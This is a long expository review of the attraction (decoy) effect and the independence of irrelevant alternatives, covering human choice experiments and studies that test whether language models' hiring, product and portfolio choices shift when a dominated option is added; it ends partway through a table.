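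Many later experiments don't offer A and B alone. They compare two menus of three, one with a decoy for A and one with a decoy for B. If the odds of A over B differ between these menus, IIA has failed, because the odds in at least one menu must differ from the odds when only A and B are offered. Regularity may still hold. Suppose A and B each get 50% when offered alone, A leads B by 46% to 38% with A's decoy present, and these shares are reversed with B's decoy present. Each decoy has moved the odds towards its target, but regularity holds because neither option's share has risen above 50%.

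Two menus of three can reveal a failure of regularity, even if the pair is never offered, provided the shifts are large enough. Under regularity, A's share alongside its decoy cannot exceed its share in the pair, and the same is true of B. The shares in the pair add up to 100%, so the two target shares cannot add up to more than that. For Simonson's beers they add up to 120% (43% plus 77%), which violates regularity. The shares of his two televisions as middle options add up to 99%, which is consistent with regularity.

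The two designs also give effects of different sizes. The cheaper beer's share rises by 12 points when its decoy is added to the pair, but differs by 24 points between the two three-option menus. Readers comparing effect sizes across studies have to check which design each study used.

### The replication dispute

By 2014 marketing researchers had published dozens of demonstrations of the attraction effect, mostly using options described by two numbers each. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) argued that the effect hardly exists outside such experiments. They tested this by presenting the same options in different ways. In one study, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33, and some also saw a decoy, a 28% chance of winning $30. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share of people choosing the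 $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When the chances appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share was 34% without the decoy and 35% with it.

The result was similar for televisions. When picture quality was given as a rating, a poor-quality decoy raised the target's share from 33% to 57%. When a photograph showed the quality instead, the decoy lowered its share from 53% to 35%, though this reversal did not recur in a much larger online sample.

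Frederick and colleagues counted 38 studies. They found a significant attraction effect in four of the five that used only numbers and in two of the five that combined numbers with pictures or words. In 27 studies, people could see, taste or otherwise judge at least one attribute without a number, and none produced a significant attraction effect. In one of these, a choice of bottled water, the decoy significantly lowered the target's share, from 70% to 52%. The 27 include attempts to repeat all five published attraction effects that Frederick and colleagues knew of with less stylised options.

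These null results concern regularity, since the researchers tested whether the target's share rose, and are not evidence that the odds stayed constant. In a study of hotel rooms, the target's share fell from 70% to 67%, but 13% of participants chose the decoy, so the odds of target over competitor rose from about 2.3 to about 3.4. With 129 participants, this may well be noise. In a tasting of soft drinks, adding diluted grape Kool-Aid cut the share of regular grape from 53% to 39%, although only 6% chose the diluted version. If that shift is real, IIA failed there too, in the opposite direction. Frederick and colleagues call this a repulsion effect and suggest that the bad drink harms the reputation of the good one.

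Yang and Lynn (2014) independently reached the same conclusion. *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect* (Hasan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) says that Yang and Lynn found no attraction effect with images or verbal descriptions, for example when people chose between Coca-Cola and Sprite and the decoy was a cheap imitation of one of them.

Huber, Payne and Puto replied the same year in *Let's Be Honest About the Attraction Effect*. They defended the effect as a demonstration that a basic axiom of choice theory fails, whether or not the effect is common in shops. They also argued that researchers shouldn't expect it when people don't notice that the target dominates the decoy, or already have firm preferences between the target and the competitor. This is a good answer to some of the null results. Someone who likes apples and dislikes oranges will not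 switch to an orange because a mouldy orange is also on offer. It is a weaker answer to the gamble results, because the same gambles produced the effect when presented as numbers but not when presented as wheels. People who saw the wheels estimated the chances accurately and almost never chose the decoy, so they seem to have noticed that it was inferior.

Hasan and colleagues tested how presentation changes the attraction effect in a registered report, meaning that the journal accepted the design before they collected the data. The 2,293 participants chose among options for six products, such as apartments, laptops and paper towels. The researchers showed the attributes as numbers or as bar graphs, in two layouts, and in all six possible orders of target, competitor and decoy, for a total of 24 three-option conditions. They found an attraction effect across the conditions. Its strength depended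 on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on the layout.

Their measure was the target's share of the choices that went to either the target or the competitor, pooled over the two possible decoys. A value above 50% shows that the odds shifted, but not necessarily that regularity failed. For walking shoes, the value was 61.7%. If 5 to 10% of people chose the decoy, as in the earlier studies that Hasan and colleagues cite, the target took about 56 to 59% of all choices, which is still above 50%, so regularity failed as well. The experiment is evidence against the claim that the effect needs numerals. But a bar graph still gives a precise measurement of each attribute, unlike a photograph or a taste, so the experiment does not overturn the null results with real fruit and drinks.

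### Wine in supermarkets

Shops offer many more options than the two or three on a laboratory menu. *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making* (Devine, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) looks for the attraction effect in 3.6 million wine purchases from a British supermarket chain. The researchers measured quality by users' ratings on a wine app and picked 20 pairs of popular wines in which one wine was cheaper and the other better. The records don't show what was on the shelves, so they inferred each menu from the wines customers bought in the same shop on the same day. They then checked whether either wine in the pair dominated the average of the other wines on the menu.

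When neither wine dominated the average, shoppers split about evenly. The log-odds moved 0.08 nats towards the cheaper wine when it dominated the average, and 0.04 nats towards the better wine when that one did. Devine and colleagues describe this as a change of roughly 1% in preference. It is about a tenth of the shift in Simonson's beer experiment, and it may not be purely a decoy effect, because nobody assigned wines to shops at random and shops that stock different wines may have different customers. The statistical model adjusts for the size of the menu, the weekend and the prices and ratings on offer, but it has no term for the shop. The outcome is again the odds between two wines on different large menus, so it is evidence about IIA but not about regularity.

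The effect was much weaker among people who bought wine often. Devine and colleagues suggest that these shoppers rely on experience or habit, which would fit Huber, Payne and Puto's point about firm preferences. Devine and colleagues also cite a large field experiment on a flight-booking site that found no attraction effect among recommended flights.

### Three kinds of explanation

Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want choose the option with the best reasons behind it. The target is better than the decoy however one weighs price against quality, which is a reason to choose it. In one recorded session, a student first chose the nearest supermarket because distance mattered most to her, then switched to another when she noticed that it beat a third on both distance and variety. Ariely and Wallsten (1995), in *Seeking subjective dominance in multidimensional space*, similarly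 propose that people look for dominance because it simplifies the decision. *Context Effects without Context* (2005) suggests that a compromise option, which combines both attributes, may be the easiest to justify when the chooser doesn't know which attribute matters more.

To test this, Simonson told half of his students that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to explain. This strengthened the attraction effect. He fitted a logit model with an extra term for any option that dominated another on its menu. The term was 1.17 nats for students whose answers were confidential and 1.61 nats for those who might have to explain themselves. The corresponding term for a middle option was 0.63 nats, and the prospect of explaining did not clearly change it, although it had in a pilot study. Reasons therefore explain the attraction effect better than the compromise effect. They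 cannot explain all of the attraction effect, because Hasan and colleagues list attraction effects in hummingbirds, honeybees and slime moulds, which do not have to justify their choices.

Another explanation is that the decoy changes how much weight each attribute gets. With beers rated 50 and 70, the target's deficit of 20 points looks large, but a decoy rated 30 stretches the range and may make the same deficit look smaller. Huber and colleagues compared two decoys, one of which stretched the range twice as far as the other. Both raised the target's share by 13 points, so they concluded that range alone was not enough to explain the effect. A third option can also change which trade-offs look good. Frederick and colleagues give the example of a car that does 25 miles per gallon for $25,000, one that does 35 for $35,000 and one that does 36 for $42,000. Going from the first car to the second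 costs $1,000 for each extra mile per gallon, while going from the second to the third costs $7,000, which makes the second look like a bargain. People need numbers to make this calculation, which may be why photographs weaken the effect.

The remaining group of theories holds that people compare options in pairs, attribute by attribute. Suppose a student scores each beer by its wins minus its losses. The $1.80 beer (the target) and the $2.60 beer (the competitor) each win once against the other, so both score 0. If she adds the $1.80 beer rated 40 as a decoy, the target rises to +1 because it beats the decoy on quality and ties on price. The competitor stays at 0 because it beats the decoy on quality but loses on price, and the decoy scores −1. Counting alone, however, predicts that a decoy worse than the target on both attributes should help the target most, because the target would then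 score +2. In the 1982 experiment, that decoy helped less than the decoys that were worse only on quality.

A leading model of this type, the multiattribute linear ballistic accumulator, gives more weight to comparisons between similar options. The decoy is close to the target, so the comparison that favours the target counts for more. This fits the 1982 pattern fairly well, because the weakest decoy was the one closest to the competitor. It also suggests why order might matter. Hasan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with rectangles in which the effect was strong in three of the four orders that put target and decoy side by side, and reversed in both orders that put the competitor between them. But the original model takes only attribute values as input and predicts nothing about layout or order, so theorists had to extend it to cover such results.

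Dumbalska and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, tried to explain the attraction, compromise and similarity effects together. Participants chose among assets that differed in price and quality. Earlier studies had placed the third option at a few chosen positions, but the researchers varied it across the range of possible prices and qualities. The resulting map had a regular structure, which a simple model could reproduce. In this model, people perceive an option's attribute values as further from those of its rivals than they really are, and all three effects are special cases of this process.

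### Whether menu dependence is a mistake

People can have good reasons to let the available options affect their choice, although psychologists often present these effects as evidence of irrationality. Luce and Howard Raiffa gave the standard example in *Games and Decisions* (1957). A man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon when the waiter offers him salmon or steak. The waiter then returns and says there are also snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak.

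A diner prefers steak in a good restaurant and salmon in a bad one, and a restaurant that serves snails is probably good. Suppose steak is worth 10 to him if the restaurant is good and 2 if it is bad, and salmon is worth 5 either way. If he gives the restaurant a 30% chance of being good, steak is worth 4.4 on average, so he should order salmon. If seeing snails on the menu raises that chance to 60%, steak is worth 6.8 and he should switch. His tastes haven't changed, and he has maximised expected utility both times.

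Sen generalised the point in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), arguing that one cannot call a pattern of choices inconsistent without knowing what the person is trying to achieve. For example, someone who would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea may go home if the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine, because the longer menu reveals something about the host. People can also care about the menu itself, even when it carries no information. Huber and colleagues repeat an example about a woman in a small town who doesn't want a hat that somebody else could also buy. If the shop sells two hats and adds a duplicate of the first, she becomes more likely to buy the second, which violates regularity.

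A shopper might use a decoy as information in a similar way. If a shop stocks several cheap wines of modest quality, she might infer that other people buy them and that cheap wine is acceptable. Huber and colleagues considered this explanation for their own experiment and called the inference misplaced, because they had made up the decoy. The explanation would also fit the weaker effect among frequent wine buyers, since people who know the wines have less to learn from what a shop stocks.

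The gambles are harder to explain this way. The participants knew the exact chance and prize, so they could learn nothing more about either from another gamble on the page. Simonson mentions two studies in which people played one of their chosen gambles for money and still showed the effect. Howes and colleagues (2016) argue that people calculate a gamble's value only roughly, so its rank against the other options is useful evidence about its value, and someone who uses this evidence well can show an attraction effect while earning more on average. That may be right, but the theory still has to explain why the effect disappears when the chance is shown on a wheel that people read accurately, and why the order of three options on a screen changes the size of the effect. A defender could say that each display produces different errors in calculation, but would then have to measure those errors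 separately, because otherwise the theory could fit any result.

Even if the diner is fully rational, fixed utilities for the dishes will predict her choices badly. One can preserve IIA by treating "steak where they serve snails" and "steak where they don't" as two different options, but then an analyst who has estimated the utility of steak from the short menu no longer knows its utility on the long one.

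## Decoy candidates and products shown to language models

In 2023 and 2024, researchers tested language models for the attraction effect, using menus like those Huber and colleagues gave their students. Adding a decoy often shifted the models' choices towards the target. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, so the results are now of historical interest. The designs are still useful because they show what an experimenter has to rule out before calling such a shift an attraction effect.

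### Hiring a nurse

In *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters and pick one candidate for a job. Their example is a nursing job, and the instructions weight two qualifications equally.

| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years | 6 years | 9 years |
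| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years | 9 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years | 7 years |

The target beats the decoy on both qualifications, while the competitor beats the decoy only on the first. A recruiter who follows the instructions should never hire the decoy and should be indifferent between the other two. The effect was measured as the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it. A positive value therefore violates regularity as well as IIA.

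Valkanova and Yordanov repeated this for six occupations. Candidates for full-stack developer, welder, house cleaner and nurse had two kinds of experience, with the same numbers as in the table. For mechanical engineers and social psychologists, one qualification was a degree. The target had a PhD and 3 years of experience, the competitor had a bachelor's degree and 6 years, and the decoy had a master's degree and 2 years.

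Language models often choose an option because of its place in the list or its label, such as "A". This is called position bias. To average it out, the researchers presented the three candidates in all six orders. For GPT-3.5, the probabilities of the 100 most likely next tokens (words or pieces of words) were available, so the researchers could read the probability of each answer letter directly. GPT-4's probabilities were not available, so they drew 100 answers for each order, or 600 per menu.

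The decoy raised the target's share in all six occupations with GPT-3.5 and in five with GPT-4, which showed no significant effect for the mechanical engineer. The average gain was larger with GPT-4. With 600 answers per menu and a starting share near one half, a gain must be about 7 percentage points to pass the 1% significance test the researchers used, so GPT-4's gains in the other five occupations were probably not tiny. In one order of the nurse prompt, GPT-4's probability of choosing the target rose from close to zero without the decoy to almost one with it.

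That order listed the decoy first, the competitor second and the target third. If the two-candidate prompt kept the same order, adding the decoy also moved the competitor from label A to label B and the target from B to C. The jump could then come from the decoy, the new labels or both, and only the average over all orders can separate these effects. GPT-4's answers within a single order were often nearly unanimous, so 600 answers provide much less information than 600 independent judgments would. The significance test shows that new answers to the same prompts would give a similar result, but it can't show whether differently worded prompts would.

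### A map of decoys

The mechanical engineer result depended on the decoy's attributes. Valkanova and Yordanov tested a third candidate with every combination of experience, from 1 to 8 years, and education, from a certificate to a postdoc. GPT-4 chose the target significantly more often when the decoy had the same degree as the target.

Some of these candidates were better than the target or the competitor, so the researchers made them ineligible by saying they lacked a work permit. Psychologists call an attractive but unavailable option a phantom decoy. In people, a phantom decoy that dominates only the target tends to raise the target's share of choices. The two models also showed this effect, though less consistently than the ordinary attraction effect.

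Ordinary decoys dominated only by the target helped the target, and those dominated only by the competitor helped the competitor. Decoys dominated by both had little effect. When both attributes were years of experience, the effect was strongest for decoys worse than the target on both. In the 1982 experiment, by contrast, decoys that were worse only on quality helped the target most. When one attribute was a degree, decoys with the same degree as the target worked best.

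GPT-4 also showed signs of a compromise effect. The target had 3 years of the first qualification and 6 of the second, while the competitor had 6 and 3. Adding a third candidate with 1 and 8 made the target the middle option, and the target's share rose. When the third candidate was itself the middle option, the target's share fell markedly. The rise is better evidence of the effect than the fall, since a strong new candidate should also take share from the target under Luce's rule. GPT-3.5 showed less of this effect, and a narrower range of third candidates influenced its choices.

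### Pronouns and warnings

In another test, the researchers changed only the candidates' pronouns, giving the target and the competitor opposite genders and varying the decoy's. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target significantly more when they shared a gender, and a male decoy lowered a female target's share in two of the six occupations. Valkanova and Yordanov compare this with research on human recruiters, in which male decoys helped male targets more than female ones. GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average. Gender made no difference to its choices in three occupations, and in the other three the decoy helped more when it shared the target's gender and that gender dominates the occupation.

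They also gave the models a warning that explained ordinary and phantom decoys, worked through an example with interpreters, and recommended comparing candidates in pairs and ignoring dominated ones. The warning did not significantly reduce the average effect in either model. Using four different descriptions of the recruiter's role also made no significant difference.

A comparison across six occupations can detect only a large and consistent change, and GPT-4's response to the warning was not consistent. The warning reduced or reversed the decoy effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, and slightly strengthened it for the other four. The prompt also required a single letter as the answer, so the models could not write out the pairwise comparisons that the warning recommended. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the warning would affect a model that can write them out.

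### Product choices before and after tuning

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further on examples of instructions with good responses (instruction tuning), and often on people's ratings of its answers. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) compared models before and after this further training. They asked the models to choose among frying pans, phones, cars or properties, each described by a price and a quality rating, and presented the options in every order. Their score is again the target's share with a decoy minus its share without one.

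| Model | Further training | Dearer option as target | Cheaper option as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | None | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human ratings | −0.02 | +0.08 |
| T5 | None | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral | None | +0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | +0.24 | −0.03 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies human-like biases. The evidence is weaker for decoys than for two other biases they tested, for which the tuned models' scores are nearly all clearly positive. Five of the six decoy scores in the table rise or move closer to zero after tuning, but only three of the six tuned scores are positive, and no tuned model has a positive score for both targets.

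The untuned DaVinci had negative scores because, the researchers found, it almost always chose the last option listed, whatever that was. With all orders equally common, the target comes last in half of the pairs and a third of the three-option menus. Its share therefore falls from 50% to 33%, a score of −0.17, which is almost exactly what DaVinci got. The target and the competitor remain equally likely to be chosen, so the model satisfies IIA and regularity once its answers are averaged over orders, even though it ignores the products.

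Tuning can therefore raise the score merely by making a model respond to the content of the options. For example, DaVinci-003 scored −0.02 for the more expensive target, which is much higher than before, but the decoy still did not help. A measure based on the odds of choosing the target over the competitor would have avoided this problem, because an extra place in the list does not change those odds on average.

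Flan-T5's two scores have another cause. Without a decoy, it chose the more expensive option almost every time, so a decoy could not raise that option's share. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes chose the decoy, even though the target dominated it. The cheaper option's share was presumably close to zero without a decoy, so it could hardly fall.

Itzhak and colleagues also tested GPT-4, without an untuned version for comparison. Because GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, they first showed it an example of an unrelated choice, such as one between a white and a black shirt. It then scored +0.38 when the target was the more expensive option and a non-significant +0.05 when the target was the cheaper one. The score of +0.38 is the largest decoy score in the study and clearly violates regularity. The gap between the two scores suggests that the effect depended on which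 product GPT-4 tended to choose to begin with.

### Ratings of medical articles

In *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, Liu and He (2024) asked nine language models and several hundred people to rate the credibility of web articles about COVID-19 treatments from 1 to 5. Each set of three contained a correct article, a misleading one (the target), and either a decoy with more obvious misinformation (the treatment condition) or a random article (the control condition). The table shows the average ratings that GPT-4o and the human raters gave the target, first with the random article and then with the decoy.

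| Treatment | GPT-4o, four searches in one conversation | GPT-4o, separate conversations | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE inhibitors and ARBs | 3.02 → 3.51 | 3.06 → 3.14 | 3.95 → 3.98 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 2.88 → 3.27 | 3.29 → 3.44 | 3.68 → 3.62 |
| Monoclonal antibodies | 3.29 → 3.62 | 3.26 → 3.54 | 3.96 → 4.01 |

All three increases were significant when GPT-4o could see its earlier ratings. When it could not, only the increase for monoclonal antibodies was significant. Liu and He suggest that the context of earlier searches strengthens the effect. None of the changes among people was significant across all sessions. By contrast, GPT-3.5 in separate conversations rated the target lower on all three topics when the decoy was present.

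The model rates the articles instead of choosing one. It can give all three a 5, so they do not compete for a fixed total, and neither IIA nor regularity applies. Replacing the decoy with a random article keeps the number of articles constant, but a difference in ratings could then come from either the decoy or its replacement. In the shared conversations about hydroxychloroquine, GPT-4o rated the supposed decoy above the target, at 3.57 against 3.27, so the decoy cannot have helped the target there by looking obviously worse. The study shows that neighbouring articles affect ratings, which is a reason to be careful when using models as judges, but it is weak evidence for an attraction effect.

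### Evidence from newer models

Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025), in *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, tested several GPT models for similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise effects, and report all four. They also found that the models' suggestions and lists of pros and cons depended on the context, so context effects are not limited to prompts that ask only for a choice. The finding is qualitative, and the models' maps of decoy effects differed somewhat from those of people. Repulsion is the reverse of attraction, so a model that shows both must respond differently to different decoys. Someone who tests only one decoy could therefore find either effect, or neither.

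In *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation*, He and Liu (2025) told models to adopt personalities such as "agreeable" or "conscientious". Without an assigned personality, the decoy raised the target's share by 3.6 points in GPT-4o, 12.8 in Llama-3-70B and 10.3 in Llama-3-8B, but lowered it by 38.5 in GPT-4o-mini. A conscientious personality increased the effect in GPT-4o to 22.8 points, although one might expect conscientious people to resist decoys.

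Their phone example makes these numbers hard to interpret. The target and the competitor cost $800 or $900, while the decoy, which usually has a weaker battery than the target, costs $600, $850 or $1,000. At $600, the decoy is cheaper than the target, so the target does not dominate it, and a sensible buyer might prefer it despite its drawback. The printed template also labels the phone "Phone C (Decoy)". If the models saw that label, they could identify the option they were not supposed to choose.

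As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested decoy candidates or products on a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a similarity effect and rejects the prediction of an attraction effect, but it tested Jev, a decision model, on text-classification tasks. *Do large language models reproduce human context effects in consumer choice?* is a plan for a larger comparison of models with people. Data collection has not begun, and the numbers on its web page are placeholders.

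Related work gives no reason to assume that reasoning removes decoy effects. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested six other biases, including anchoring and framing, in four model families that included GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The reasoning versions were no less biased than the non-reasoning ones, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. But most of the biases ran in the opposite direction from the human ones, so the decoy effect in people is not enough to predict one in these models.

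In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) offered 12 models, including GPT 5.4, pairs of products without decoys and varied the stated reason for buying, such as a small treat or an ordinary purchase. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the cue suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Neither larger model size nor reasoning reliably reduced this effect. Context therefore still affects recent models' product choices, but it is unknown whether adding a dominated option does too.

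The missing experiment may also need different products, with similar ratings for the target and the competitor. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) gave models menus of three products. Having the highest rating raised a product's chance of being chosen by 91 percentage points with GPT-5 and by 98 with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. If a model almost always takes the highest-rated product, a decoy can hardly change its choice when the ratings clearly differ, so finding no decoy effect in that case would be weak evidence about close choices.

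### What could produce the effect

Position bias is the easiest explanation to test. It is strong when options are about equally attractive, as the target and competitor are in decoy experiments. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) presents pairs of financial options in both orders and counts how often a model chooses the same position both times. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one option dominated the other, but it happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk and 42% of comparisons between options with equal estimated utility. Position also matters for reasoning models on longer menus. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, listing a product first lowered o3's chance of choosing it by 32 percentage points.

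The hiring study used all six orders, which rules out a simple version of this explanation. Swapping the target and the competitor turns each order into another of the six. If a model rejects the decoy and then chooses between the other two only by their place in the list, it will choose each equally often over all orders, so the target's share cannot exceed 50%.

That control does not rule out a more complicated version of the explanation. If the model favours the competitor in the pair, and a longer list makes it rely more on position, the target's share will rise towards a half even if the decoy does not make the target more attractive. The decoy map is evidence against this, because a third candidate dominated by both others makes the list just as long but changed choices little, and one dominated by the competitor shifted choices towards the competitor.

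The models may also have recognised a textbook example of the decoy effect. Popular writing about pricing often describes the effect, and three options with two tidy numbers each closely resemble the usual examples. A model that recognised the test might repeat the familiar result or try to avoid it. He and Liu suggest that some of their negative scores, including GPT-4o-mini's, may reflect excessive self-correction.

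Changing the setting from beer to nurses is only a partial control, because the pattern of numbers stays the same. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tests attraction and compromise effects in models that imitate individual consumers. Its new products remove any memorised wording but could still follow a recognisable pattern. The hiring map is a better control, since few textbooks describe what happens at every position of the third option. The warning, which named and explained the effect, hardly changed the average result. This is less informative, because the models may already have recognised the effect without being told.

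A broader explanation is that models imitate human text, since a model could pick up the human tendency without remembering any particular example. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, show that models can readily copy preferences. They invented two currencies of equal value and told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that people preferred one of them. The models then preferred it too, even when the only evidence was that people took 12 units of it over 11 of the other, a choice that doesn't show which currency people like.

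In a later experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih gave the models scientific papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more than gains. The models showed more loss aversion when the paper described a stronger effect, even though the text called it a bias. A warning about decoys might likewise strengthen the decoy effect. Valkanova and Yordanov saw the effect strengthen slightly in four occupations with GPT-4, which would fit this explanation but could equally be noise.

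None of the untuned models showed a significant effect, which suggests that learning to imitate human text is not enough to produce it. This evidence is limited, because a model that always picks the last option cannot reveal what it has learned about products. Itzhak and colleagues could not inspect all of the tuning data, but they suggest that similar questions and answers in it may be responsible for the effect in tuned models.

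The remaining explanation is that the models respond to dominance itself, treating the fact that the target beats the decoy as a reason to choose the target. The map supports this for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since the decoy helped whichever candidate dominated it. But dominance cannot be the whole explanation, because changing the decoy's pronoun changed the size of the effect in GPT-3.5 even though the decoy's qualifications stayed the same. Similarity between the target and the decoy seems to matter too, perhaps because it makes them easier to compare. The dominance explanation is compatible with imitation, because a model could have learned from human writing to treat dominance as a reason.

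A model that responds to dominance does not necessarily make a bad decision. In the nurse prompt, the target and the competitor are equally qualified by the employer's own standard, so the employer does no worse if the model uses the decoy to break the tie. A test in which the competitor is clearly better would show whether a decoy can make a model choose the weaker candidate. How the model breaks the tie still matters to the candidates, and Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant who knows about the effect has an incentive to submit a second, slightly worse CV under another name.

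## Portfolio choices with a dominated third asset

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) tests IIA directly by measuring how an added option changes the odds between the other two, whereas the hiring study measured how a decoy changes one candidate's share of choices. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve language models to choose between two financial assets, then added a third that was worse than both. The odds between the original two shifted in all twelve models, but by very different amounts.

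### Softmax as a logit rule

If a language model must answer with a single token, such as A or B, the softmax function gives answer i the probability

P(i) = exp(s(i)/τ) / (sum of exp(s(j)/τ) over all tokens j).

Here s(i) is the model's score for the token and τ is the temperature. Higher temperatures make answers more random. This is the multinomial logit formula, with scores in place of utilities and 1/τ in place of the scale. Machine-learning researchers call the raw scores "logits", which can confuse readers who know the word from choice models. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains the usage for these readers.

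One way to sample a token at temperature 1 is to add an independent Gumbel draw to each score and take the highest total. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) uses a version of this method and justifies it by Luce's axiom. Buchanan and Foster prove that the method is equivalent to ordinary sampling for one-token answers, so a model's choice of letter has exactly the form of a random utility model, including the noise.

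Within one prompt, IIA holds whatever the model has learned, because the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores. If the scores are 5 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C, and the temperature is 1, the probabilities are 70.5%, 26.0% and 3.5%, ignoring other tokens. If a programmer blocks the C token, A rises to 73.1% and B to 26.9%, but the odds of A over B remain 2.72. The same would be true of a model with random scores, so this isn't evidence of stable preferences. It does mean that researchers can discard tokens other than A and B, which received about a quarter of Llama 3.1 70B's probability, without changing the odds between A and B.

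Adding asset C to the prompt changes the text from which the model computes all its scores, so the scores of A and B can change too. Blocking the C token doesn't undo this, because the prompt still lists the asset. A's score might become 4.6 and B's 4.4, which would cut the odds of A over B from 2.72 to 1.22. The softmax formula allows this, so only an experiment can show whether adding a third asset changes the odds.

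The exact result also holds only for one-token answers. A model that reasons first may write a different chain of thought each time, and each chain leads to its own scores for A, B and C. The overall answer probabilities are averages over these chains, much as mixed logit averages over tastes, so even blocking the C token could change the overall odds of A over B.

### Twelve models and a worse asset

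Buchanan and Foster tested seven open-weight models, whose internal scores anyone can read, and five closed ones: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. In the main experiment, the models had to answer without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster described each asset by its expected return and standard deviation (a measure of how widely returns vary, and so of risk), asked the model which asset it preferred, and ended each prompt with "I choose Option".

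Expected returns ranged from 2% to 18% and standard deviations from 10% to 55%. For example, a menu could include a safer asset with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 20%, and a riskier one with 14% and 40%. Neither dominates the other, since the riskier asset has a higher expected return. Both would dominate a third asset with an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 45%, which has a lower expected return and more risk.

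To remove position bias, the researchers presented each pair in both orders. Suppose the log-odds of A over B are 2.0 when the safer asset is A, and −1.0 when it is B. Half the difference, 1.5, is the preference for the safer asset. The remaining 0.5 is a bias towards the label A or the first position, and it cancels out. The researchers corrected the three-asset menus in a similar way.

For each menu, let D be the change in the corrected log-odds between the two original assets when the third one is added. The IIA index is

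2 / (1 + exp|D|).

For a single menu, exp|D| is the factor by which the odds change, so the index is 1 if the odds stay the same, 2/3 if they double or halve, and 1/2 if they triple or fall to a third. Adding the red bus in the textbook example would give an index of 2/3. The made-up scores above, which take the log-odds from 1.0 to 0.2, would give an index of 0.62.

### Near-perfect on pairs, much worse on IIA

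Averaged over menus, the index ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. The models did far better on pairs. When one asset dominated the other, every model always favoured the dominating asset, a condition that Buchanan and Foster call monotonicity. They also tested transitivity, which requires a model that favours a over b and b over c to favour a over c. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest score, 0.857, and the others all scored above 0.95. Guessing on the last comparison would give about 0.5.

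Buchanan and Foster conclude that the models are coherent about the economic content of the options but sensitive to features that should not matter, such as labels and dominated assets. On this reading, the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable, but their strength is not. An analyst who fits utilities to the model's choices could then trust the ranking even where the utility values do not carry over to a longer menu.

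Inverting the formula gives the size of the shift in log-odds, |D| = log(2/index − 1). An index of 0.5 corresponds to a shift of about 1.1 nats. Gemma 4's index of 0.122 corresponds to 2.7 nats, which would turn an even split into 94% against 6%, and Llama's index of 0.920 corresponds to 0.16 nats. For comparison, the decoys in Simonson's beer experiment shifted people's log-odds by about 0.6 nats.

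These conversions are approximate, because an average index doesn't determine the average shift. Suppose the third asset moved the log-odds by 4 nats on half the menus and not at all on the rest. The average index would be 0.52, which converts to a shift of 1.05 nats, though the true average is 2. Any error from this averaging is an underestimate, because the index falls more and more slowly as the shift grows. The figure of 2.7 nats for Gemma 4 is therefore, if anything, too low.

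### Dividing by the scale

Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B also differ in how sharply they respond to any difference between assets. Buchanan and Foster fitted each model's choices between pairs with a utility equal to the expected return minus a penalty for risk:

V = return − β(return² + standard deviation²).

One unit of utility V is worth one percentage point of expected return. The fitted scale κ is the change in log-odds per unit of V. It is 1.482 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for Llama 3.1 8B, so the same difference in V changes Gemma 4's log-odds 38 times as much.

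The IIA index uses log-odds, so it mixes the effect of the third asset with the model's scale. Dividing each shift by that scale converts it to points of return. The shifts in the table are rough calculations from the published averages, and Buchanan and Foster do not report them.

| Model | IIA index | Shift in nats | Fitted scale | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.16 | 0.039 | 4.1 |
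| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.36 | 0.098 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.40 | 1.044 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.48 | 0.162 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.74 | 0.311 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.88 | 0.488 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.503 | 1.09 | 0.284 | 3.8 |
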